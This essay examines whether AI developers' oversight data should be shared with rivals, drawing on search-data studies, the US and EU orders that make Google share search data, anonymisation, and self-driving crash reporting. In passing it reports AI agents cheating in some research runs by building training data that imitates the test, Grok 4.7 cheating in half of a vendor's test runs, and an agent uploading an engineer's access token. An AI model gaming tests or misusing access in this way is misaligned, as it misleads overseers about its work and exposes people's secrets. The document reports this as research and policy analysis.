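Once people have described a failure and can measure it, fixing it may not require many private records. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Each problem already had public tests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read published research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan the next attempt. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

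The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

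In all of this, people chose the problems and the tests. The agents never had to notice that models deceive or decide what would count as deception, which is harder to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that both people and other agents miss. Clear tests reduce this danger but don't remove it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including training data built to imitate the test, and excluded those runs.

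If a small company can generate thousands of examples of a failure after learning that it exists, it has less need for bulk access to a large company's trajectories. It would most need to learn of the failure in the first place, because a generator cannot be relied on to reveal it. A clear report from one small company that sees a rare failure could be enough for many others to start generating variations. The report would probably need enough detail for them to build several different tests of the failure, because Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test did not produce a general fix.

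Small companies would also need some real cases to check that the fix works outside the simulator. Real cases are much harder to get than artificial ones, and even Anthropic had only 52 for its monitor. A modest shared set of real failures, used only for testing, could therefore help these companies more than a far larger collection of ordinary logs.

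## Experiments on how much search data improves search

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a monitor improves as its developer adds examples of real failures, but economists have measured something similar for web search. A search engine logs its users' queries and the results they click, then uses this log to rank results for the next person with the same query. Like oversight data, these logs are a by-product of running a service, and the company can keep them to itself. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, so it has far more clicks to learn from than any rival.

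Two recent studies estimated how much those extra clicks improve search, and their results seem to disagree. One found that a small search engine needed more data to answer rare queries well. The other predicted that Google's data would barely help Bing.

### A small search engine with fewer clicks

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested how much data matter by working with Cliqz, a privacy-focused search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its software and its index of web pages fixed and changed only the number of past clicks that the software could use. This isolated the effect of data, which comparing Google with a small rival cannot do because Google may also have better software.

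Cliqz sorted a week's queries from April 2020 by popularity and divided them into five bands. The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each band, and Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 using twelve different amounts of its data, from 0.1% to 100%. Two research assistants and 563 people hired online in Germany then rated the results for 493 of these queries at five of those amounts, along with Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. They scored each list of up to five results on a scale from 1 (as bad as no results) to 7 (completely satisfied), without knowing which search engine had produced it.

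| Band | Share of distinct queries | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz's rating | Google's rating | Cliqz's gain from 50% to 100% of its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.32 | 0.00 |
| Popular | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 0.03 |
| Less popular | 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.16 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.77 | 0.13 |
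| Rarest | 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.70 | 0.31 |

The ratings come from the paper's supplement, and the last column is the difference between two estimates in its regression. Cliqz came within about 0.2 points of Google in the three more popular bands. It trailed by a full point in the rarest band, where more data also helped most. Each rare query gets few searches, but the two rarest bands together made up 74% of traffic. Weighted by traffic, the last doubling of Cliqz's data raised its rating by about 0.2 points, roughly a quarter of its average gap with Google.

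Larger cuts in data hurt the results more. With a tenth of its data, Cliqz lost 0.93 points on the rarest queries and none on the most popular. With a hundredth, it returned no results for half of the 493 queries and lost 0.61 points even on the most popular ones.

Going from 20% to 100% of the data added 0.33 points for the middle band of "less popular" queries, almost as much as the 0.35 it added for rare queries. Most of the middle band's gain came before the halfway mark, whereas rare queries were still improving when Cliqz had used all its data.

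Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because a search engine that actually had less data would also have trained worse software on it and had noisier click counts. But the way Cliqz removed data may have exaggerated the effect of having less of it. Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down. At the 50% level, a page with ten clicks kept five, but a page with one click kept none. Keeping a random half of the records would have preserved about half of those single clicks. Rare queries depend more on single clicks than popular ones do, so the rounding probably exaggerated how much they lost.

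The size of the gap with Google also depends on which queries are included. Excluding queries for which Cliqz returned no results at one or more data levels shrinks the gap in the rarest band from 1.00 to 0.49. The excluded queries are probably the hardest, and failing to answer them makes a search engine worse, so the larger figure is closer to what users would notice.

Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing search data is necessary for competition, though probably not sufficient. Their experiment does not establish that it is necessary, because it tested only one way of improving rare results, and better software might be another. They also leave open whether Cliqz could have matched Google with enough data. Cliqz never found out because it announced its closure within days of the experiment.

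Cliqz collected its clicks through its browser and a Firefox extension, which recorded what people searched for and chose on any search engine, including Google and Bing. This is directly relevant to sharing because it means that clicks on one company's results improved another company's results.

### What a doubling of data buys Bing

Google has long argued that the returns to search data fall quickly. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using internal Bing logs that Microsoft gave them. They selected 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and tracked each one for the next year, covering 12.2 million searches. They measured quality by click-through rate, defined as the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

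The researchers counted only the changes in clicks that came with a change in the top result. Simply comparing early and late searches would have been misleading, because the people who make a given query change over time. When news breaks, the first people to search for it want to read the story, while later ones may only want to check a date and so click less. The method assumes that more data help a search engine only by changing which results it shows and in what order.

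The curve they found is very close to a logarithm:

rate = *a* + *b* ln *N*

Here *N* is the number of past searches for a query, *a* is the rate after the first search, and *b* sets how fast the rate rises. Doubling *N* adds the same amount wherever it starts:

*b* ln(2*N*) − *b* ln *N* = *b* ln 2 ≈ 0.69*b*

Bing's average rate was 23.5%. Allcott and colleagues predict that it would reach 24.8% with 4.28 times the data, which is roughly what Google has. Dividing the gain of 1.3 percentage points by ln 4.28 gives a *b* of about 0.9 points, so a doubling buys about 0.6 points. That is six more clicks on the top result in every 1,000 searches. (Their fitted curve bends slightly less than a logarithm, so this *b* is an approximation chosen to match their prediction.)

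| Bing's data, compared with now | Predicted rate | Extra data needed for this step |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 23.5% | none |
| 2 times | 24.1% | 1 times the current amount |
| 4 times | 24.7% | 2 times |
| 8 times | 25.4% | 4 times |
| 16 times | 26.0% | 8 times |

Each further improvement of the same size takes twice as much new data as the one before. The value of one extra search is about *b*/*N*, so it is inversely proportional to the number of searches the engine already has. If every query received 1,000 extra searches, a query with ten past searches would gain about 4 points, one with 1,000 would gain 0.6, and one with a million would gain about a thousandth of a point. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the average gain would be 1.55 points, most of it from rare queries.

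This weakens Google's argument. The returns from more data fall quickly, but they fall separately for each query, and many queries are too rare for their returns to fall far. At Bing, 38.7% of searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times in a year.

Whether 1.3 points is a small gain depends on what it is compared with. In *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), He and colleagues studied the logs of two large search engines and found improvements of two to three points on rare queries, where both companies' rates were around 70%. They argued that if a newcomer could reach 60% with no data of its own, two or three points would cover 20% to 30% of the range in which search engines compete.

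### Whether better results win users

Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out why so few people use Bing. They recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months.

When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and showed them how to switch, only 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing after the payment ended. Many of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. The researchers also used the extension to reverse the order of Bing's results for some of the paid users, without telling them. Bing's later share was 3.4 percentage points lower among these users. The difference was not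 statistically significant, but the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

Shared data would therefore improve Bing's results slightly, but most Google users would never see the improvement and the rest might barely respond to it. In the researchers' simulation, giving Bing access to Google's data leaves Google's share of the US desktop market unchanged at 88.9% and benefits the average user by one cent a year. Even if users know how good Bing is and choose freely, the effect on market share is less than half a percentage point. By contrast, making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would reduce Google's share by 15 percentage points.

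The researchers call their analysis of data more speculative than the rest of the study because it needs strong assumptions. The analysis uses only new queries, so they had to extrapolate to very popular ones. It covers desktop searches by people who were more educated, richer and more likely to be white than American adults overall. Their estimate of how users respond to quality is imprecise, but sharing data still has only a minor effect when they assume the strongest response their data allow. The simulation includes only Google and Bing, so it cannot show whether shared data would help a new company enter the market.

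Both research teams had connections to the dispute. Three of the five members of Allcott's team had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft might have welcomed a finding that Bing badly needed Google's data, but the team reported the opposite. Jens Prüfer, who worked on the Cliqz study, had argued for compulsory sharing in earlier work, and Germany's finance ministry provided funding for the study.

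### How both studies can be right

Cliqz and Bing had very different amounts of data. Under the logarithmic formula, a company's gain from Google's data depends on how many times larger Google's collection is than its own. Bing would multiply its data by about four and gain 1.3 points. A company with a hundredth of Google's data would multiply its data by 100 and gain about 4 points, if the formula holds over that range.

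Queries that were rare at Cliqz were also less rare at Bing, which had many more users. A query that Cliqz saw once a week could have reached Bing dozens of times in the same week, so Bing could already answer many of the queries that Cliqz struggled with.

The two teams also measured different outcomes. Cliqz's raters judged a list of up to five results, while Allcott and colleagues counted clicks on the first. If more data improve the second and third results, the rating goes up, but the click-through rate may not change. The Cliqz experiment did not test whether better results increase market share. Klein and colleagues point out that Bing added ChatGPT in 2023, at great expense, and that market shares hardly changed. They present this as a test of whether better algorithms can make up for less data. But if most Google users never try Bing, they would not notice an improvement, whether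 it came from better algorithms or more data.

The two studies' results still differ for popular queries. Allcott and colleagues' logarithmic curve gives every query the same gain from a doubling of data, but Cliqz's last doubling did not improve results for its most popular queries. Those queries already scored above 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement, and the rounding may have exaggerated the contrast with rare queries. The curve could also be wrong for popular queries, since no query in Allcott and colleagues' sample had more than about 3,000 searches. In both studies, one extra record adds very little for a query the company has seen often and much more for one it has seldom seen.

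Other work on large companies fits this pattern, as Klein and colleagues summarise it. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari and colleagues, 2019) found that predictions from Amazon's data improved as its records covered a longer period, but by less and less. *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2023) found that more data improved the results of Yahoo's search engine, and that the engine learned faster when it could track individual users. De-identification would remove that advantage, so a rival could learn less from a shared log than the original company does.

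### Borrowing a rival's suggestions

A company can also share what it has learned from its data without handing over the data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company that paid a leading search engine for suggested searches. When someone began typing in the company's app, the app requested suggestions from the search engine, mixed them with its own and showed the most promising. For 108 days in 2021, the company withheld the search engine's suggestions from a random half of 2.39 million users.

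Those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would have dropped to 47.7%. This implies a smaller fall, of about 0.9%, in clicks on the top search result. They also searched as often as before so, as with Bing, a measurable change in quality had little effect on how much people used the product.

The loss fell from 8% to 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% by the end. Lei and colleagues think that the company's own suggestions improved as it collected more clicks on them, and the loss was smaller for queries that people had already searched for more often. The loss also shrank among people who were new to the search bar, so users getting used to worse suggestions is probably not the only reason. If Lei and colleagues are right, a newcomer can replace some of the leader's help within months, and a newcomer that relies on that help may build up its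 own data more slowly.

Neither the researchers nor the company could see how the leader produced its suggestions. The experiment therefore measured the combined value of the leader's data and software, and raw logs alone might have been worth less. An equivalent for AI agents would let a competitor submit its agents' actions to a leading company's monitor and receive a verdict on each. The leader could keep its logs private, but the competitor would have to show the leader what its agents were doing.

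Past clicks are little help with events that have only just happened. In *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019), Claussen, Peukert and Sen compared a news site's human editor with an algorithm that chose stories from readers' past behaviour. The algorithm could attract more clicks than the editor once it had enough data on a reader, although the benefit of further data soon diminished. The editor did better on breaking news and with readers on whom the algorithm had little data. A monitor faces a similar problem with a new kind of agent failure, because it has few or no past cases to learn from.

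### How data could tip a market

These experiments measured how data affect quality over weeks or months. In *Competing with Big Data* (2021), Prüfer and Schottmüller used a mathematical model to study many rounds of competition. According to Klein and colleagues, the model shows that the market can tip (one company ends up with nearly all the customers) and that every company then has less reason to innovate.

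The model depends on several assumptions. Companies collect information about users at almost no cost by serving them, and keep it to themselves. The more information a company has, the less it costs to improve its product. Users move towards the better product. The leader can copy a challenger's improvement quickly because the leader's data make improvement cheap.

Suppose a small search engine could spend £3 million on a feature that would earn it £5 million if it stayed ahead. The leader can match the feature for £1 million because its search log is larger. The challenger might earn £1 million before that happens, so it would lose £2 million. Its investors expect this and refuse to fund the feature. The leader expects it too and, with no challenger to fear, has little reason to spend even £1 million, so users don't get the feature even though either company could have built it.

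If the leader had to share its log, the challenger's costs would fall. The challenger might then build the feature, and the leader would have to innovate to keep its customers. Prüfer and Schottmüller conclude that sharing would benefit society only if data reduce the cost of improvement enough.

The feedback in which more users bring more data and better results looks weak between Google and Bing. When Allcott and colleagues included it in their simulation, it strengthened the effects of the policies they simulated by only about 1%. But the simulation does not include companies' decisions about how much to invest in quality. The predicted benefit of one cent a year therefore leaves out the most important gain in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, which would come from companies investing more in quality.

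Google overtook Yahoo even though Yahoo had more users, which appears to contradict the model. Klein and colleagues reply that search did not yet depend on user data. Yahoo sorted websites by hand, and Google at first ranked pages by the links between them. Google began to learn from clicks in 2001 and led the market by 2003. If they are right, a company with a better method can overtake a rival with more users before usage data become the main source of improvement, but doing so afterwards is much harder. AI agents may still be in the earlier phase, because their leading developers entered the market recently.

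### From clicks to failures

Extra search data helps most where a company has little, and this is the lesson from search most likely to hold for oversight data. If monitors also improved logarithmically with data, a company with five examples of a failure would gain as much from five more as a company with 5,000 would from another 5,000.

A sharing rule should not rely on a small random sample of each company's logs, though regulators might prefer one because it sounds modest and protects privacy. Cliqz could answer only half of its test queries with 1% of its data. A 1% sample of an agent's logs would be almost entirely routine work and would miss most failures that had happened only a few times.

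Search data also come with labels, since a click is a rough judgement that a result looked useful, whereas somebody has to find and label each AI safety failure. Allcott and colleagues had 12.2 million searches labelled by clicks at no extra cost, while Anthropic had 52 real cases for testing its monitor. Individual clicks are often mistaken, but many of the mistakes cancel out over thousands of searches. A handful of failures is too few for this to happen. Users' approvals of an agent's actions are also plentiful, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that they provide little information about safety.

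Click data may also be more useful to other companies than data on model failures. Someone who searches for a bank's website wants the same page from Google as from Cliqz, so each company can learn from the other's clicks, whereas two companies' models may fail in different ways.

The evidence on market share matters less for safety than for competition. A monitor that learned from shared failures could stop an agent from wrongly issuing a refund or deleting a file, even if no customer noticed or changed supplier. It could also prevent far greater harm than any the search studies measured, since a poor search result usually wastes a few seconds, while one harmful action that the monitor misses can lose a company's data.

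## Orders requiring Google to share search data

Google is under orders in both the United States and the European Union to share its search data with rivals. A US court issued its order after finding that Google had broken antitrust law. The EU order is based on a statute that applies whether or not Google has done anything wrong. Both orders let AI companies receive the data, and Google is challenging both.

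### The American court order

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and search advertising. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* explains that Google had protected these monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements. Google's offence was not a refusal to share data, but sharing is part of the remedy, intended to take away some of what Google gained from those agreements. Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025, and the court's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the details that December.

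The order requires Google to share data about its web index, including each page's address, when Google first saw it and how likely it is to be spam. Google must also share the user data behind two of its search models, GLUE and RankEmbed, which includes information Google collects when it answers rare queries. It does not have to share its algorithms or advertising data.

A recipient can be a search engine, a seller of search advertising or a provider of generative AI products that answer questions, and it can qualify before it enters the market. It must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest in search. It pays Google's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more copy of the data. The federal and state governments that sued will choose the privacy safeguards with the help of five technical experts, and Google then has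 up to six months to put them in place.

Google must supply the user data at least twice during the order's six years. The court will set the number, based partly on how useful the data remain after the privacy safeguards are applied. Two deliveries could help a rival with rare queries that stay the same for years, such as the part number of an old boiler, but not with new ones. For new queries, a rival can license Google's live results for five years. It can use them for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year and a shrinking share after that, so that it has a reason to build its own search engine.

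Google appealed in January 2026. It argued that Mehta went too far in ordering it to share data with AI companies such as OpenAI, and that it could never recover trade secrets once revealed, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). In May, Mehta refused to suspend the order because sharing was still months away, though MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* notes that Google can ask again. The government has also appealed, to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. If the appeals court finds that Google did not break the law, the duty to share will end along with the rest of the order.

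### The European statute

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival search engines, on request, its data on queries, rankings, clicks and views. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The gatekeeper must first anonymise users' personal data, which should leave no realistic way to tell who made a search.

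This duty has applied to Google since March 2024, but Google's first offer attracted only one licensee, which bought a small sample. The trade publication PPC Land reports the details from the published decision of the European Commission, which enforces the Act. Google released data once a quarter, and the data were 4.5 months old on average when they arrived. A full quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Google also removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries under its privacy rules.

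In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply. They ended on 16 July with a binding decision that carried no fine, because such proceedings do not determine whether a company has broken the law.

| | US judgment | Google's first EU offer | EU decision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Data behind two search models | Queries with average ranks and click counts | Individual searches, with positions, clicks and viewing times |
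| Frequency | At least twice in six years | Every quarter | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| Price | Marginal cost | €1.50 to €9 per 1,000 queries | Cost of sharing plus a capped return, with a higher margin in exceptional cases |
| AI chatbots | Eligible | Excluded | Eligible if they search the web |

Google argued that a chatbot is not a search engine. The European Commission replied that chatbots such as ChatGPT use a search component that finds and ranks web pages much as an ordinary search engine does. It also worried that Google's search data would give Google's own chatbots an unfair lead. Chatbot providers can therefore receive the data, but the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that they may use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose models. A recipient also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must have offered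 search there for two years or, if it is newer than that, have raised more than €50 million.

Google must finalise its prices by January 2027. On 29 September 2026, it announced an appeal to the EU's General Court, saying that the decision would expose people's private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*).

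### Why privacy rules remove the rarest queries

Deleting names from a search log does not make it anonymous. In 2006, AOL released a log after replacing usernames with numbers. One person's searches mentioned numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. No single search identified the person, but together they did, because they were all listed under the same number.

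A common way to protect privacy is to release only data that many users share. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. But 80% to 90% of distinct queries over such a period come from a single user, so the rule removed nearly all distinct queries. It removed only 30% to 40% of total searches, because popular queries make up so much of the traffic. A rival therefore received the queries it could already answer, but not most of those that had improved Cliqz's results.

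The Commission's solution is to check the parts of a query separately. Under the new rule, a query passes if more than 50 signed-in users have used each word, or each name, address or similar item. The decision gives the example "bus from dundrum to red cow". Perhaps only one person typed that exact phrase, but many people have used each of its words. The rule removes only 10% to 20% of distinct queries. A separate limit removes the longest 5% in each language, though the two groups probably overlap.

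Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. The bus query became "dundrum to red cow", which had a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1 but no longer showed that the searcher wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

Other steps in the Commission's method make it harder to link searches to a person. Google must delete account details and exact times, and each search must have the same location, language and device type as searches by at least 1,000 users. Google may link no more than three related queries from one person. Contracts address the remaining risk by requiring recipients to keep the data apart from their other data, delete them after 13 months and never try to identify anyone. Independent auditors will check that recipients comply.

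Google and the Commission disagree about whether this is enough. In April, Google told journalists that its security team had linked queries in the proposed dataset to named users in less than two hours. The Commission replied that Google's testing had lasted at least two months, involved 10 to 15 engineers and produced carefully chosen worst cases. Experts hired by the Commission tried to work out which searches came from the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, they were right as little as 10% of the time for queries on similar topics, and did little better than guessing for unrelated queries. Their report also gave one success rate as 20% when the correct figure was about 50%, which the Commission called a clerical error.

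Both sides had a stake in their results, and they measured different risks. The Commission's tests suggest that identifying large numbers of people would be hard. The tests are less reassuring for people whose searches are unusual, and contracts cannot reverse a leak once it has happened.

### De-identifying agent logs

Agent logs would be harder to share safely than search data. A programming agent's trajectory can include a company's private code, passwords and customer documents, so a mistake could expose the company's secrets as well as its users' identities.

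The Commission's method works for search because queries are short. Suppose each detail in a record has a 95% chance of being common enough to release, independently of the others. A six-word query would have a 74% chance of passing (0.95⁶), compared with 8% for a trajectory with 50 details (0.95⁵⁰). The trajectories that passed would mostly be short and routine, and so the least useful for safety.

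Limiting how many steps may be linked would not work either, because the links between an agent's actions make a trajectory useful. The lesson in the refund example depends on five steps (the complaint, the order lookup, the £480 proposal, the clerk's refusal and the corrected payment), and a limit of three linked steps would split them up.

Replacing sensitive details would be better than deleting whole records. For example, Anthropic's agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and the failure would still be clear if a placeholder such as "access token" replaced the token. A refund record can likewise omit the shopper's name and order number, but if a cautious filter also removes the amounts, nobody can see that £480 was ten times too much.

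Code and documents are harder to disguise because the safety of an action may depend on their contents. A monitor needs the contents of a file and the user's request to determine whether an agent deleted the right file. Somebody who understands the failure would have to rewrite such records by hand, which might be practical for 52 failures but not for 500,000 sessions.

Another option is to keep the records in one place and let rivals test their monitors there. The Commission rejected a similar arrangement hosted by Google, partly because the Commission's experts had struggled to use Google's system. A neutral host might avoid that problem. Testing would also need fewer records than training, though the host would have to report scores without revealing the test cases.

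### When refusing to share breaks the law

A company may usually refuse to share its data unless a special statute like the Digital Markets Act requires it to. Four court decisions set out the main exceptions.

| Case | What the company refused | When a refusal can be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| *Verizon v. Trinko* (US, 2004) | Proper service for rivals that relied on its telephone network | Rarely; the main example is a monopolist that ends a voluntary, profitable arrangement to harm a rival |
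| *Bronner* (EU, 1998) | Home delivery of a small rival's newspaper | Access is indispensable, refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the applicant, and the company has no objective justification |
| *IMS Health* (EU, 2004) | A licence to use its copyrighted format for drug-sales data | As in *Bronner*, and refusal must also block a new product that customers want |
| *Android Auto* (EU, 2025) | Making Google's in-car system work with another company's app | The company built its system for others to use as well, and refusal could harm competition; access need not be indispensable |

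Some lower American courts also require a monopolist to share an "essential facility" if rivals need it, they cannot reasonably duplicate it, and sharing it is practical. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected this doctrine.

A small company that sued a leading AI developer for refusing to share its oversight data would first have to prove that the developer is dominant. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and American courts usually require a higher share. The French authority's figure of 84% covers three companies that compete with one another, so it does not show that any of them is dominant. The small company could argue for a narrower market, such as programming agents, but it would have to show that customers could not easily switch to something else.

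In the United States, a claim against a developer that has always kept its logs private would probably fail under *Trinko*, because the developer has not ended any sharing arrangement. A developer would be at more risk if it had shared logs profitably for years and then stopped in order to weaken a rival. That risk could discourage companies from starting to share.

In the EU, indispensability would be the hardest element to prove. The small newspaper in *Bronner* could not rely on being unable to afford its own delivery network. It had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation as large as the dominant company's. Similarly, a small AI company could not rely on its own lack of customers. It would have to show that even a developer as large as the leader could not afford to collect the data, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each already run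 agents at scale. The defendant would also point to substitutes such as artificial trajectories and paid tests. The claim would be stronger for a rare failure that only one company had seen, though the claimant would need some way of knowing that the record existed.

Harm to competition would be almost as difficult to show. A company with a poor monitor can stay in business, as xAI has done even though Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs. A poor monitor might cause an accident that injures many people without removing any competitor from the market, and such injuries do not count as harm to competition under these legal tests.

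*IMS Health* would matter if copyright or a similar right protected the data. A rival that wanted to build the same kind of monitor would probably fail the new-product requirement. A specialist company might have a better chance if it planned a product that no developer offers, such as a monitor that works across every company's agents.

*Android Auto* removes the need to prove indispensability, but it fits private logs poorly because developers collect them for their own use. It might apply to a dominant developer that sold access to its monitor and then turned away one rival, but that rival would gain only the monitor's verdicts, not the records behind them. In either situation, the developer could also defend its refusal on privacy or security grounds, and that defence would be strong for unedited logs.

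### Whether sharing needs a new statute

Under existing law, a developer could be compelled to share oversight data mainly as a remedy for some other violation, as when a US court ordered Google to share search data. Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act does not apply to oversight data because it covers only search data. Requiring developers to share oversight data regularly would therefore need a new statute.

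*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, makes a broader case for setting rules in advance. It argues that several layers of the AI industry are concentrated, and that governments should use the tools they have long applied to networks and utilities, such as duties to treat customers equally, alongside antitrust lawsuits. Such a rule for oversight data could settle the format, price and security of sharing without requiring each applicant to win a lawsuit. Lawsuits can be slow. The American government sued Google in October 2020, and more than five and a half years later Google had still not shared any data under the order.

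But rules set in advance can also be slow. Article 6(11) had applied for 28 months before the Commission specified what Google had to do, and the explanation ran to more than 300 pages. Those requirements covered clicks and queries, which search engines have recorded in similar ways for years, whereas agent logs have no common format and their contents change quickly. For example, a law written in early 2026 might have required companies to share human approvals just before Anthropic's auto mode began to replace many of them.

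In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court also objected that forced sharing can reduce the incentive to build something valuable and that it requires courts to set prices and terms, which they do badly. A regulator may be better at setting terms, but it still depends on the company for information. In 2025, the Commission waited more than three months for a usable sample of Google's Irish search data and then found inconsistencies in it. A statute could preserve the incentive to investigate failures by letting companies charge for that work and for de-identifying the records, much as the EU decision lets Google recover the cost of sharing.

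The cost of compliance could also keep small companies out. Recipients of Google's data in Europe must pay for a separate secure system and regular audits. Large AI companies can afford this more easily than the newcomers the policy is supposed to help.

These burdens are easier to justify for a small set of serious failures than for complete logs. A law limited to such failures would not need to depend on market power. It could apply to every company that runs agents at scale, including the retailers and software companies that may hold the most complete records, and no one would have to prove that the data were indispensable to a competitor.

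## Why self-driving companies keep crash data to themselves

The United States already imposes a duty of this kind on companies that make or operate self-driving cars. Since 2021, they have had to report serious crashes to the government, whatever their market share. Self-driving cars are the closest existing match to AI agents. They depend on machine learning, act with little human help and seldom fail badly, and each company keeps its own records of the failures. Yet the companies rarely share more than the law requires.

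### What employees said

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies keep crash data to themselves. It is based on interviews with twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with records of crashes and near misses. Half came from the traditional car industry and half from specialists in automated driving. All of them saw benefits in sharing. One complained that cars from many companies repeatedly record the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. They did not think privacy was the main obstacle, since most of their companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes an excuse.

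A bigger obstacle is that the records reveal how a company builds and improves its cars. One interviewee's team looked for people lying on the road, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a serious collision. A rival that saw the team's labels would learn this method. The same interviewee said that recordings could reveal the design of the sensors, and another said that they often came from prototypes the company had never released. Records can also expose a car's weak points. One engineer reviewed the images that the model had got wrong, added similar ones to the training data and tested the model again, so her files showed the system's faults and how to fix them.

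Some interviewees worried about legal responsibility too. Many rare events involve a driver who is breaking the law, for example by using a phone, and drivers might refuse to let a company collect data that could be used against them. (Aviation eases a similar fear with non-punitive reporting.)

The other main obstacle is that staff regard safety knowledge as a competitive asset. One employee called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market. This knowledge is expensive to produce because raw recordings don't mark near misses, so somebody has to find and describe them. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. This expense gives some support to Abbott and Marar's objection that firms will invest less if rivals can use the results for free. But the interviews show only that companies dislike sharing, not that they would collect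 less data if they had to share it.

Most interviewees also believed that their own company led the field in some kind of data work. A company cannot check this without seeing its rivals' data, so it may be guarding something they already have.

No interviewee reported using outside crash data to design cars. Interviewees used public datasets for other purposes, such as comparing algorithms and gaining publicity. This fits the claim that companies cannot get their rivals' crash records, but it also means nobody in the study could say how much those records would help.

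Twelve interviews can show which reasons exist, but not how common they are. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, who may be more open than most people in the industry, and all the interviewees represented a Western viewpoint. They were engineers, researchers and technical managers, not the lawyers and executives who usually decide what a company releases. The interviews took place in 2023, a year of layoffs and closures in the industry, which may have made people more protective.

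### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sets the federal reporting rules. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes on public roads in which an automated system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag went off. For self-driving cars, the company must also report within five days if any vehicle needed towing, and must report many lesser crashes monthly. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

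The 2025 amendment made the order less demanding, for instance by dropping many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car. In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would leave the order unchanged. It rejected requests to add near misses and total mileage, partly because reporting them would create more work for companies. It already expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, at roughly two hours each. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation.

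California asks for more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) compares them with the old ones.

| | Federal order | California's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Serious ones within five days, many others monthly | The same reports, even if the federal order lapses |
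| Near misses | Not required | Hard braking on faster roads, for test vehicles only |
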